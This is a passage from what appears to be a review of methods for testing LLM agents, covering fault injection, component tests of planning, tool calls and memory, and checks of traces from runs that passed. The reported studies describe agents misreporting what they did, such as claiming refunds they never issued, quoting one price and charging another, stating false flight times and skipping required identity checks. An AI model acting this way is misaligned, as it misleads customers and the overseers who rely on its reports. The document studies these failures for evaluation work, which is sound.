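pass: ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

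fail: ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693

If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the regression, the agent passes the test when the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and fails when it rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. An agent that passes every trial finishes after 20 trials. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% needs about 54 on average, because each failure cancels out roughly six passes.

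Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test cut the number of trials from 100 to 22. A second method reduces each trace to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, covering features such as tool use, length and cost, and checks whether two sets of fingerprints differ. He reports a "detection power" of 86% for this method, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests.

These figures don't show how well either method detects a fault. Bhardwaj introduced no regression in this experiment, and the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. The pass/fail tests had no drop to find, so their 0% is not a failure. The 86% reflects differences between fingerprints, but without a known fault we can't tell how many of them mattered. The sequential test stopped at exactly 22 trials every time because the agent never failed. The saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

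The evaluation took 7,605 trials on five models and cost $227. A check with 100 trials cost 29 cents on average, and one with 22 trials cost 6 cents. But the tasks were short, and in the first phase four of the five models averaged fewer than 150 tokens per trial. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 22 trials of a single task would cost $110 to $330. He also claims a saving of 100% from reusing saved traces, but acknowledges that detecting a regression in a new version requires new runs. AgentAssay proposes a way to measure what whole-agent tests miss, but it reports no mutation scores, and Bhardwaj was still preparing the experiments with deliberate regressions.

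### Faulty tools in running agents

Experiments that break an agent's tools during a run give more direct evidence, because they score the whole agent's final outcome. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, placed a layer of software between six models and a set of simulated services, such as a file system and a travel-booking site. In each faulty run, the layer made one tool call go wrong. The call timed out, reported a missing tool, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

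Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. He compared the final state of each simulated service with the state the same model reached in a separate run without a fault. A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault judged whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem.

| Condition | Same final state as a run without a fault | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
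| No fault | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 91.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 91.2% |

Even without a fault, two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly lowered the score, so a tester looking at final states would probably have missed the other three faults.

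The wrong values are the most worrying case. Agents raised no problem in 41% of those runs, yet the final states matched almost as often as usual. The fault changed what the tool returned but not the service's records, so an agent that only reads a wrong value may pass it on to the user without altering those records. A grader that also checks the facts in the agent's replies, as τ-bench does, could catch some of these errors.

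The three faults may still have harmed the final states somewhat. The 95% interval for the baseline runs from 53% to 73%, so the experiment could easily miss a drop of several points. Matching an earlier run also doesn't mean the task was completed, since a model that makes the same mistake twice counts as a match.

The final states also hid a difference between models. Kraishan paired reasoning models with standard models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups' recovery rates did not differ detectably. Telling one pair of models to check every tool result didn't help them notice more faults.

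Lasting faults can do much more visible damage. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. To get a realistic mix, they classified 57,240 issue reports and code-change discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects and drew faults in the proportions they found. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results without an error message, and the rest were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent, meaning they affected every later call.

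The experiment covered two open models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, with 1,350 runs in total. A third of the runs were controls that used the injector without any faults, and the injector had no significant effect by itself. With faults, the average task-completion score, assigned by a language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 88% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and framework, still finished without timing out, crashing or exhausting the step limit, compared with 95% to 100% in the control. A team that tracked only whether runs finished would therefore miss most of the damage that grading the answers reveals.

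In 55 of the 450 runs with the fault profile, no fault reached the agent, in some cases because it never called a tool, so those runs could not reveal a broken tool. Without them, the completion score falls by 67% instead of 60%. Tasks that an agent can apparently solve without its tools are also poor tests of those tools. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 runs in which the agent gave a plausible answer without using suitable tools, and 21 such runs in the control.

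The two experiments don't isolate the effect of fault duration, because they also differed in models, tasks and scores. Public issue reports contain more lasting faults than everyday use does, and Iannillo and colleagues describe their mix as a stress test. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a testbed that can separate the effects of brief and lasting faults. It breaks the first call to a chosen tool, and a setting determines whether later calls fail or succeed.

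### Corrupted memory

Memory faults need a different kind of injection because the damage may have happened in an earlier session. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives examples from shopping and travel tasks. The tester can change the user's stored shoe preference from black to red, restore an outdated preference for economy flights, or add a note about another user.

*MemDoctor* (2026) traced such errors from the memory to the final answer, using one model and 20 scenes from a question-answering benchmark. Distorting a record raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 points compared with a control edit. The increase was 68 points when the model had no other evidence, but only 10 when other records or images still supported the answer. The same damage can therefore look severe or slight depending on the tasks in the test suite.

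At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distorted records were still in memory, where they could affect later answers. The experiment measured answers, not actions, so it can't show how often a corrupted note would lead an agent to make a wrong payment.

### Whether the agent could have known

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, examined when an agent should have noticed an injected fault that spoiled its run. They injected false facts into 1,191 runs of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. One of these faults blocks a change to a reservation while the tool still reports success. The agent has only this false report to rely on unless it reads the reservation again before replying, which would show that nothing has changed.

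Both agents may give the customer the same wrong answer, but only the first has ignored evidence. He and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false fact and contrary evidence appeared. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the fact in 17 runs and afterwards in 27. An end-to-end score can't separate the two groups, although they need different repairs. In the first group, the agent has to compare tool results better. In the second, it has to check its work before it replies, or the tool has to stop reporting success when a change fails.

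## Tests of one part alone: planners, tool calls and memory

Fault injection shows which tests detect a known fault, but not how well a part works without an injected fault. Researchers have built large component tests to measure this for planners, tool calls and memory. Some also ran the whole agent, so we can check whether a good score for a part goes with a good score for the whole agent.

### Grading a plan before anything runs

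In an end-to-end test, a bad plan and a good plan carried out badly can lead to the same failed task. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by grading the plan itself. The benchmark has 4,209 cases from 22 domains, divided into five settings, and some of the cases include images or video. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on it.

| Setting | Cases | What the model receives | What counts as success |
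|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | A request and a list of tools | A complete and correct plan |
| Next steps | 900 | The record of a half-finished run | The right next one to three actions |
| Extra tools | 1,500 | Either of the above, plus 2 to 10 irrelevant tools | A correct plan or action |
| Broken tool | 300 | A half-finished run in which a key tool returns an error | Switching to a substitute tool |
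| Unsolvable task | 400 | A request with contradictory demands, or with a missing fact, image or tool | Refusing |

In a test of a whole plan, the model writes out every step at once, with the tool, the arguments and a reason for each. No tool runs, so a slow service or a failed call can't lower the score. A language model then judges whether the plan is correct, grades how serious its faults are, and flags six types of error, such as breaking a constraint or misunderstanding a tool. The judge has a reference solution but accepts any other feasible plan that meets the constraints. A plan for the kettle complaint would fail if it put `issue_refund` before the customer's consent.

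All 12 models did better at choosing the next steps than at writing a whole plan. The gap was small for GPT-5 (77% against 75%) and large for GPT-4o (58% against 20%). Sun and colleagues confirmed the gap on 300 matched cases, so differences between the tasks don't fully explain it. Irrelevant tools also lowered scores more on whole plans, where GPT-5 fell from 77% to 55%, than on next steps, where it fell from 85% to 79%.

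These results suggest that planning involves several skills, which a single score would combine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the substitute in 77% of the broken-tool cases, about as often as the best models, but it refused only 16% of the tasks from which the researchers had removed a necessary tool. A change to an agent can also improve one skill and harm another. When Qwen3-VL-235B reviewed its own answers against the list of error types, its score rose from 29% to 58% on whole plans but fell from 78% to 74% on next steps.

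To test whether better plans lead to better runs, Sun and colleagues took 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks that run the whole agent, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench). Three models each wrote a plan and carried it out. Each model then revised its plan in response to criticism from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, and carried out the new version with the same tools and settings, so the revision was the only intended difference between the two runs.

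On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, but the average reward (maximum 1) rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. For any one model, a gain of that size on 200 tasks could be chance, but all three models improved on both benchmarks, so better plans probably help. The plan score was bound to gain more than the reward because the critic checked for the same types of error that the plan score counts.

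The plan score was a poor estimate of the level of success. Before the revision, the judge accepted only 35% of GPT-4o's plans, but the model's average reward was 0.56, so it must have earned reward on some tasks with rejected plans. After the revision, 83.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans were correct but its reward was 0.69, so it must have made mistakes carrying out some correct plans. Sun and colleagues suggest that when plans score well but runs score badly, the developer should look at how the agent carries out its plans.

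### The decisions behind a tool call

A tool call involves several decisions, and a tester can check each one with a different fixed input. The model has to decide whether to call a tool, which tool to call, what arguments to give it and, when a task needs several calls, what order to make them in. For the refund agent, the checks might look like this.

| Decision | Fixed input | Correct response | Possible error |
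|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | "Please refund my order", with no order number | A question to the customer | The model invents an order number |
| Which tool | The complaint and the record of order 4471 | `check_policy` | `issue_refund`, or a tool that doesn't exist |
| Which arguments | The order, the policy and the customer's consent | Order 4471, $40, card | $400, or an amount in the wrong format |
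| What order | The complaint and all three tools | Policy and consent before payment | Payment first, or the same call twice |

Ordinary code can grade most of these responses, because a tool call has a name and a fixed set of fields. A tester usually needs a person or a language model only for free text, such as the question to the customer.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One of them, *ToolScan*, sorts tool-call errors into seven types: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, bad formatting, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. Another, *NoisyToolBench*, found that models tend to make up a plausible value when a request leaves out something they need, a weakness that tests with only complete requests would miss. Sun and colleagues saw the same weakness in their unsolvable tasks, where GPT-5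 refused 80% of requests with contradictory demands but only 40% of those with missing information.

Models are now good at choosing a single function and filling in its arguments. Albayaydh and colleagues find strong and steadily improving scores for this on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. Performance drops substantially when a task runs over several turns, when the model has to keep track of what has changed, or when it should not call any function. The size of the drop depends on the tasks. For example, GPT-5.5 still completed most of the long chains in Wan and colleagues' simulated services.

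The right tool call in a long task depends on earlier events, which a single-call test leaves out. If the kettle's owner writes again an hour after her refund and says "I'm still waiting for my money", the model should look up the order and tell her the refund has gone through. If the test contains only her message and the list of tools, a model might pass by starting a new refund. The tester can avoid this by using the saved context of a real second conversation, including the note about the first refund, as the fixed input.

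Tests should also make calls the same way the deployed agent does. Many providers offer a function-calling mode that makes the model write its calls in a set structure. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a comparison from the Berkeley leaderboard, in a category with several functions. Models in this mode averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, while models that received the function descriptions as ordinary text averaged 21. The two groups may have contained different models, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who tests in one mode and deploys in the other can't assume the score carries over.

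### When an agent's memory helps

Memory is harder to test, because a fact can be in the store, and even in the model's context, without affecting what the agent does. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures each stage in simulated customer support for a shop, IT operations and personal assistance. Its benchmark, MERIT, groups sessions into short series about the same people or systems. In one session, a customer might agree on a partial refund but tell the agent not to issue it yet. A later session might change the amount. In the test session, the customer asks for the agreed refund without naming the amount, and the agent passes only if the final database is correct.

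Two safeguards ensured that success depended on memory. A program checked that the answer appeared nowhere in the test session's input or in the initial database. A test session also counted as a success only if the agent produced the correct state during that session. Mishra and Mishra added this rule after early runs in which agents issued the refund as soon as it was mentioned, which made the later test look like a success.

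They compared an agent without memory with agents that had one of five kinds:

- the full text of earlier sessions;
- a search that retrieves the notes most similar in meaning to the current request;
- a summary that a language model rewrites after each session;
- a store of facts in which a new value replaces the old one;
- a combination of the fact store and the search.

The instructions, tools and other settings stayed the same. A pilot of 9,940 sessions used one model, and a further 13,500 sessions used three models. All 23,440 sessions together cost $42.57 in model fees.

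In the pilot, agents without memory solved none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session and 83% to 100% of the others. Removing the memory would therefore barely change the score on a suite where few tasks depend on it, such as the 500-task suite in which only 20 tasks used it. On the easiest dependent tasks, which needed one unchanged fact, every kind of memory raised the success rate to between 55% and 100%.

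The kinds of memory differed more when a fact had changed. Across the three models and three domains, agents with the search solved 30% to 95% of these tasks, those with the summary 80% to 100%, and those with the fact store 70% to 100%. The search keeps both the old and the new value and may return them together without showing which is current. The summary and the fact store normally replace the old value with the new one. In the pilot, combining the search with the fact store gave worse results than the fact store alone, because the search brought the old values back.

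A stale record can lead to an action that is wrong but looks routine. Suppose a customer and the shop first agree on a $20 refund for a chipped lid and later raise it to $25. The search returns both notes, and the model requests $20. The order exists, the amount is below the price and the customer has asked for the money, so the tool pays and the agent confirms the refund, with no sign of an error in the run.

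A recall test might not catch this. In the pilot's changed-fact tasks, the search returned the latest value in 55 test sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A component test that checked only whether the right note was present would have passed all 55. The true number may be a little above 30, because Mishra and Mishra identified the value by matching text in the tool calls, which sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted. A better memory test would also check that the old value is absent or clearly marked as out of date.

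They also planted outdated records in the shop tasks. With 30% of records outdated, success with the combined memory fell by 25 points. Only this fall remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiment was small, with 50 sessions for each combination of memory, domain and difficulty, and some of those sessions didn't need the memory. Three repeats of one search configuration scored 45%, 90% and 75%, so a single run would have been a poor basis for choosing a memory.

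The method of writing to memory mattered as much as the type of memory. In the shop, a summary that cut off older text scored 0% on changed facts, while one written by a language model scored 100%. In IT operations, the fact store's score on tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40% when a language model replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts. Testing the writing step alone, by comparing the saved facts with the session they came from, would help locate such a loss.

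Mishra and Mishra included the cost of running the memory in their comparison. On the easiest shop tasks, the fact store raised success from 0% to 100% for about $0.0002 more per session than no memory. Supplying the full text of earlier sessions cost about $0.0008 more. In each domain, the most economical memory gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar as the full text.

An end-to-end score can also make an unrelated failure look like a memory failure. Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 75% of one set of changed-fact tasks when it had the full text of earlier sessions, whereas the three main models solved all of them. In its failed runs, it quoted the agreed amount correctly but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was the customer's word. A real shop might well prefer this caution. The trace shows that the agent remembered the amount, but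 the final score doesn't show whether it failed because it was cautious or because it forgot.

### Recall scores and success at tasks

Most developers of memory systems report recall scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 systems in *Harness the Memory* and found that two sets of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, made up 62% of all benchmark use. They then tested 11 kinds of memory in one harness, with the same model and prompts for each comparison, on recall questions and tasks. The tasks were ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming problems. These are some of the results for one model, Qwen3-32B.

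| Memory | Recall score on LoCoMo (0 to 1) | Household tasks solved | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| Keyword search | 0.49 | 21.6% | 19.6% |
| Search by meaning | 0.58 | 27.6% | 18.2% |
| Graph of linked facts | 0.68 | 23.1% | 16.2% |
| Facts trained into the model's weights | 0.40 | 29.9% | 14.2% |

The graph had the best recall of all the memories but helped little with the household tasks. Training the facts into the model gave poor recall but one of the best household scores. The rankings also changed with the model. With Gemma 4, the graph was again best at recall and came last on household tasks, but it came first on programming.

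With only 134 household tasks and 148 programming problems, Huang and colleagues treat most of the gaps between memories as too small to be certain. One clear difference was between keyword search and a memory that distils past attempts into short strategies. The strategy memory solved 32.1% of the household tasks. It has no recall score because it stores lessons from actions and can't be applied to conversations.

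A setting that improves recall can also harm the agent. When Huang and colleagues retrieved 20 notes instead of one, recall on LoCoMo improved for every memory system they tried. On household tasks, going from one note to five lowered the best memory system's success rate by about seven points. Measurements inside one model may explain the drop, since adding notes shifted the model's attention toward them and away from the rest of the context. This shift helps when the answer is in the notes but hurts when it depends on what is in the room. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because they measured attention in a smaller model than the one in the household experiment.

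In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that agents with nearly perfect scores on tests like LoCoMo do badly on their benchmark, MemoryArena, where later sessions depend on earlier ones. In one set of tasks, the agent buys six products that must fit together, such as a television and then a stand of the right size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% of the individual purchases but only 12% of the sets of six. Across all the tasks, the agents' average success rates ranged from 9% to 20%.

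These figures are weaker evidence about memory than they seem. Some of the tasks require research-level mathematics or itineraries with 30 linked slots, so an agent with a perfect memory could still fail them. He and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark tests retrieval, reasoning and action together. Memories are also not always nearly perfect at recall, since none scored above 0.72 on LoCoMo in Huang and colleagues' harness. MERIT isolates the effect of memory better because its agents could solve the ordinary tasks but, without a memory, scored zero on the dependent ones.

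### Whether skill in the parts adds up

This problem appeared in dialogue systems before it appeared in agents. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* that component scores did not always agree with the performance of the whole system. Albayaydh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about agents and call it the non-composability of sub-skills. Their clearest example is *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark that tests planning trips under many constraints at once. GPT-4 satisfied individual constraints fairly often but produced a plan that met all of them only 0.6% of the time. Later systems raised this to about 10% with stronger reasoning models and to about 65% with programs that verify the plan.

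A gap of this kind can appear even when the parts don't interact badly. An agent that has to get many things right will fail more often than it fails at any one of them, because the chances of success multiply. To show that the parts interfere with each other, a researcher has to compare the agent's results across every combination of parts included and left out.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a model: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to review each step. The test questions required facts from several documents, and scores from 0 to 1 measured the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, tools alone gave a score of 0.233, averaged over ten repeats, while all five additions together gave 0.177. A developer who tested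 each addition for its own purpose would have had no reason to expect the full set to do worse than tools alone.

Yet the harm was largely predictable from the additions' separate effects. Liu fitted a formula that gives each addition one fixed effect, whatever else is present:

score = c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅

Each s is 1 if the agent has that addition and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the score without any of them. This formula explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding terms for pairs of additions made it worse at predicting left-out combinations. So in this experiment the effects of the parts mostly added up, and some were negative.

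This result supports component testing, but less strongly than the percentage suggests. Agents with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, so whether an agent had tools would by itself explain much of the variation. The effects also came from adding a part to a working agent, and a developer can't learn them by testing a planner or a memory separately. Liu found less interference in larger models, and all the configurations tested with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398. For a strong model on simple questions, the extra parts may add cost without changing the score much.

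### Dividing the credit between parts

When a developer upgrades several parts at once, she may want to know how much each contributed. Suppose she can give the refund agent a better planner, a better way of filling in arguments, or both. The table shows how many tasks two hypothetical agents solve.

| Upgraded parts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Planner only | 50% | 60% |
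| Arguments only | 60% | 70% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

In agent A, upgrading the planner first adds 10 points (from 40% to 50%), while upgrading it after the arguments adds 30 (from 60% to 90%). The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every possible order of upgrades, so the planner's value is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and the arguments' value is (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points. Together they equal the total gain of 50. Removing one upgrade at a time from the finished agent would instead give values of 30 and 40 points, which add up to 70, or 20 more than the agent gained.

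For n parts, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the success rate with only the parts in S upgraded, and the sum covers every set S that doesn't include part i. The factor in front is the share of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

The Shapley value doesn't show how the parts work together. In agent B, upgrading the planner adds 20 points and upgrading the arguments adds 30, in either order. Its Shapley values are therefore the same as agent A's, although the gain from each upgrade depends on the other only in agent A. A developer who can afford only one upgrade would gain 10 points from the planner in agent A and 20 in agent B. She should keep the table of scores as well as the values.

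Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used this method in CapaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks. They built an agent with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all running on the small model Llama 3 8B. They then tested all 16 combinations of keeping Llama or substituting a stronger model in each module. The original agent solved 21.6% of algebra problems. Upgrading only the planner to Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't help, apparently because the agent couldn't carry out the better plans, and the score fell to 18.4%. Upgrading the action module too raised it to 63.2%, and adding the reasoning module brought it to 78%.

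If Shapley values describe the modules well, choosing the model with the highest value for each module should produce a strong agent. This mixed agent beat the best single-model agent in four of the seven domains, including shopping, where it scored 43.3% against 37.5%. It equalled the best single-model agent in two domains and did worse in mathematics, with 83.8% against 86.6%. One likely reason is that the values describe how a module works alongside Llama 3 8B, and it may work differently alongside a module that uses another strong model.

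The values depend on the rest of the agent. When Yang and colleagues replaced the default model on one set of tasks, 92% of pairs of models kept their order for reasoning, but only 72% did for planning and 58% for reflection. Random rankings would agree on about 50%. Each extra module also doubles the number of combinations, and each combination needs a full end-to-end test.

### Agents without a separate planner

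CapaBench could swap planners because its designers had built the planner as a separate part. Many agents are just a model running in a loop, and the model plans, chooses tools and writes to memory in the same stretch of text. In the survey *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang and colleagues describe planning, tool use and memory as categories that are "analytical rather than mutually exclusive". A memory can store plans, and the plan determines when the agent searches its memory. One might object that a "planner score" for an agent without a separate planner measures something that doesn't exist.

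The objection is strongest against tests that ask for a written plan. An agent that decides one step at a time may never write one in normal use, so the test measures how well the model writes plans on request. Even an agent that writes a plan may ignore it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, revising the plan was the only intended change and the results improved slightly, so written plans seem to have some influence on what those agents do. But the models often succeeded after a bad plan and sometimes failed after a good one, so a plan doesn't reliably show what drives an agent's actions.

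A tester can avoid relying on the plan by testing how the agent chooses its next action from a saved context, which is what a planner would do. This works even if one model does everything. The next-steps setting of the Agent Planning Benchmark is a test of this kind.

For the refund agent, the tester could save the context after the policy check and make two copies that differ only in whether the customer has agreed to the amount. The model should request `issue_refund` if she has agreed and ask for her consent if she hasn't. If it requests the refund in both copies, the consent rule isn't controlling the action, whatever the model wrote in its plan. The tester could check memory the same way, by making two copies with different refund amounts in the notes to see whether the model acts on the notes.

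Tests from a saved state still miss several kinds of failure. They supply the finished context directly, so they miss faults in the code that searches the memory and puts the context together. The saved runs also come from an older version of the agent. A new model may reach situations that none of the saved runs contain, or never reach the ones they do, so the tester has to collect new states after each major change. If the test continues beyond one action, the tester also has to restore the database, not just the text.

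A run can also go badly even when each step is sensible. In Sun and colleagues' tests, every model's score fell as the number of actions it had to predict rose from one to three, even though it had the results of all the earlier steps. A model might correctly look up the order, check the policy and ask for a photograph, then do all three again because the customer changed the subject. Each action would pass its own test, and the loop would show up only in the record of the whole run.

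## Traces of runs that passed: right outcome, wrong steps

A refund agent that looks up the same order three times wastes a little money, but the customer still gets her refund. Paying before she has agreed to the amount is more serious, as is telling her the money will arrive tomorrow when the payment tool returned an estimate of five days. An end-to-end test that checks only the payment records will pass a run with either fault if those records end up correct. Such a run is a corrupt success, meaning that it reaches the right outcome but breaks a rule or misinforms the user on the way.

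Researchers find corrupt successes by comparing the steps in traces of runs that passed an end-to-end grader with the agent's instructions. Unlike fault injection, this method doesn't require breaking anything on purpose, so a team can apply it to saved traces.

### Checking what the agent did and said

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied this method to τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. They ran four trials of each task with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Their four main checks compare the agent's actions and messages with the policy, the tool results and each other.

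| Check | What has to agree | A failure on the kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | It pays before the customer confirms the amount |
| Policy faithfulness | What it says about the policy and the policy itself | It tells her that the shop gives refunds for 60 days, when the limit is 30 |
| Execution consistency | What it claims to have done and its tool calls | It says it has paid the refund but never called `issue_refund` |
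| Data faithfulness | The facts it reports and the tool results | It gives her a receipt number that the payment tool never returned |

Two further checks concern the customer. One asks whether the agent respected her stated wishes, and the other whether it answered her direct questions. Cao and colleagues multiply all six results by the ordinary end-to-end result to get a gated score:

gated success = success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × wishes respected × questions answered

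Each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a single failure makes the product zero. Suppose the agent refunds $40 to the right card with the customer's consent, but tells her that the limit for refunds is 60 days. The run passes the end-to-end test, but its gated score is 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. The average gated score over many runs is the share of runs that reached the right outcome without a detected violation.

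### How many successes were corrupt

GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its shop runs, but only 58% of the runs both succeeded and passed all six checks. Corrupt successes were therefore 21% of its runs and 27% of its successes (21/79). The table gives the same calculation for all three models, along with pass^4 (success in all four trials).

| Tasks and model | Success | Gated success | Share of successes that were corrupt | Pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
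|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Shop, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Shop, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the tasks. The checks also changed the ranking on the shop tasks, where Mistral had succeeded more often than Kimi but had far fewer clean successes. The ranking on the airline tasks stayed the same.

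Gated pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%, because a single violation in any of the four trials fails the task. GPT-5 completed 87% of the shop tasks without a violation at least once in four attempts, so it could follow the rules on most tasks but didn't do so reliably.

Three of the airline runs show how an end-to-end grader can miss serious errors:

- A customer told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member. Her profile said "regular", but when the agent passed her to a human colleague, its note called her a Gold member. The grader checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.
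- Kimi moved a customer to the correct flights but told him that one of them left at 5 p.m. The search result said 11 p.m.
- Mistral quoted a customer $69 for an upgrade, obtained his consent, and then charged him $209.

The end-to-end test could have caught Kimi's error if the task had required the agent to state the correct departure time. Requiring the agent to state the $209 charge would not have caught Mistral's error, because the agent reported the charge, but only after making it. To catch that error, a test has to compare the amount the customer agreed to with the amount the airline's system charged.

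In the airline runs that passed, the most common violation was breaking the policy for GPT-5 (35% of its violations), misstating the policy for Kimi (48%), and misreporting data for Mistral (28%). A developer who switches models may therefore need to watch for different violations.

### How far to trust the count

A language model, GPT-5, judged whether each run passed the checks, using the policy, the task's expected solution and the full trace. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and agreed with 124 of those judgements. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's share of corrupt successes in the airline tasks from 27% to 25%. They also reviewed 150 randomly chosen judgements and confirmed 89% of them.

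Reading the 131 cases could reveal false alarms but not missed violations, because they didn't include the runs that the judge had cleared. Cao and colleagues give no figure for missed violations, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and may have been more lenient with them. Even so, Mistral's last place in the shop looks secure. GPT-5 would have as many corrupt successes as Mistral only if the judge had missed violations in about two-thirds of the GPT-5 successes it cleared. Kimi's position in the airline is less certain, since missed violations in about one in seven of the cleared GPT-5 successes there would close the gap. Other researchers have measured how accurately models locate errors in traces, mainly using failed runs.

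Some of the original successes were accidents. In one airline task, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 refused, offered her a new booking for $186, and asked her to confirm. She said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no turn to book the flight. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the grader would have failed it.

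The judge recorded this as a broken promise, although the agent had no chance to keep it. Cao and colleagues attribute four of Mistral's 14 execution errors to conversations that ended this way. This run still had a real violation, because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a colleague after she had refused.

In another run, Mistral probably passed only because the conversation ended early. It offered to upgrade three passengers to business class for a total of $1,197, which was the price for one passenger. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before Mistral could act. The correct outcome was no change, because the true price was over the customer's budget.

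The human review was not entirely consistent either. In the task with the ticket that can't be cancelled, Cao and colleagues call GPT-5 correct for refusing to add insurance after the booking, but they count it as an error when Mistral says that customers can add insurance only when they book. Mistral's run had other serious violations, so it wouldn't be clean even without this one. The example shows that people also need a precise list of rules to grade a trace reliably.

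The gated score also ignores severity, so a minor omission fails a run just as an unauthorized charge does. One of Kimi's errors, for example, was a statement that passengers can't modify a basic economy ticket, which left out that they can upgrade the cabin.

### When most violations are trivial

Severity matters even more when a tool checks every instruction it can find. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For the airline in τ²-bench, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order and combination of its steps. A model then grades each trace against the rules for about two cents.

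AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) where Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect τ²-bench reward. This is weak evidence about current agents, because the model dates from 2024, and about harm to customers, because one minor violation was so common. Claude often wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the instructions forbade but which doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. Across all 140 Claude runs, successful or not, this made up 449 of the 723 violations. It occurred in 128 of those runs, so most of the 48 probably include it.

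Other violations were debatable. In 11 cases, the agent did a sum itself despite instructions to use a calculator tool. One was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct. Skipping the tool is still a risk, because the next sum might be wrong, but it did this customer no harm.

An average over all the rules can favour the model with the most dangerous fault. o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call, and it scored 81 out of 100 on the rules about steps, compared with 59 for Claude. But it was the only model that skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account, which it did seven times. Counting violations of the identity rule separately avoids this problem.

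Sharma and colleagues warn that developers may start to ignore the tool's reports if it flags every stylistic lapse alongside serious security failures. Human reviewers checked 13 of the violations it reported in the telecom tasks and found no false alarms. That result is encouraging, but 13 cases are too few to establish an error rate, and a correct report can still be about something trivial.

### Coding agents that pass by luck

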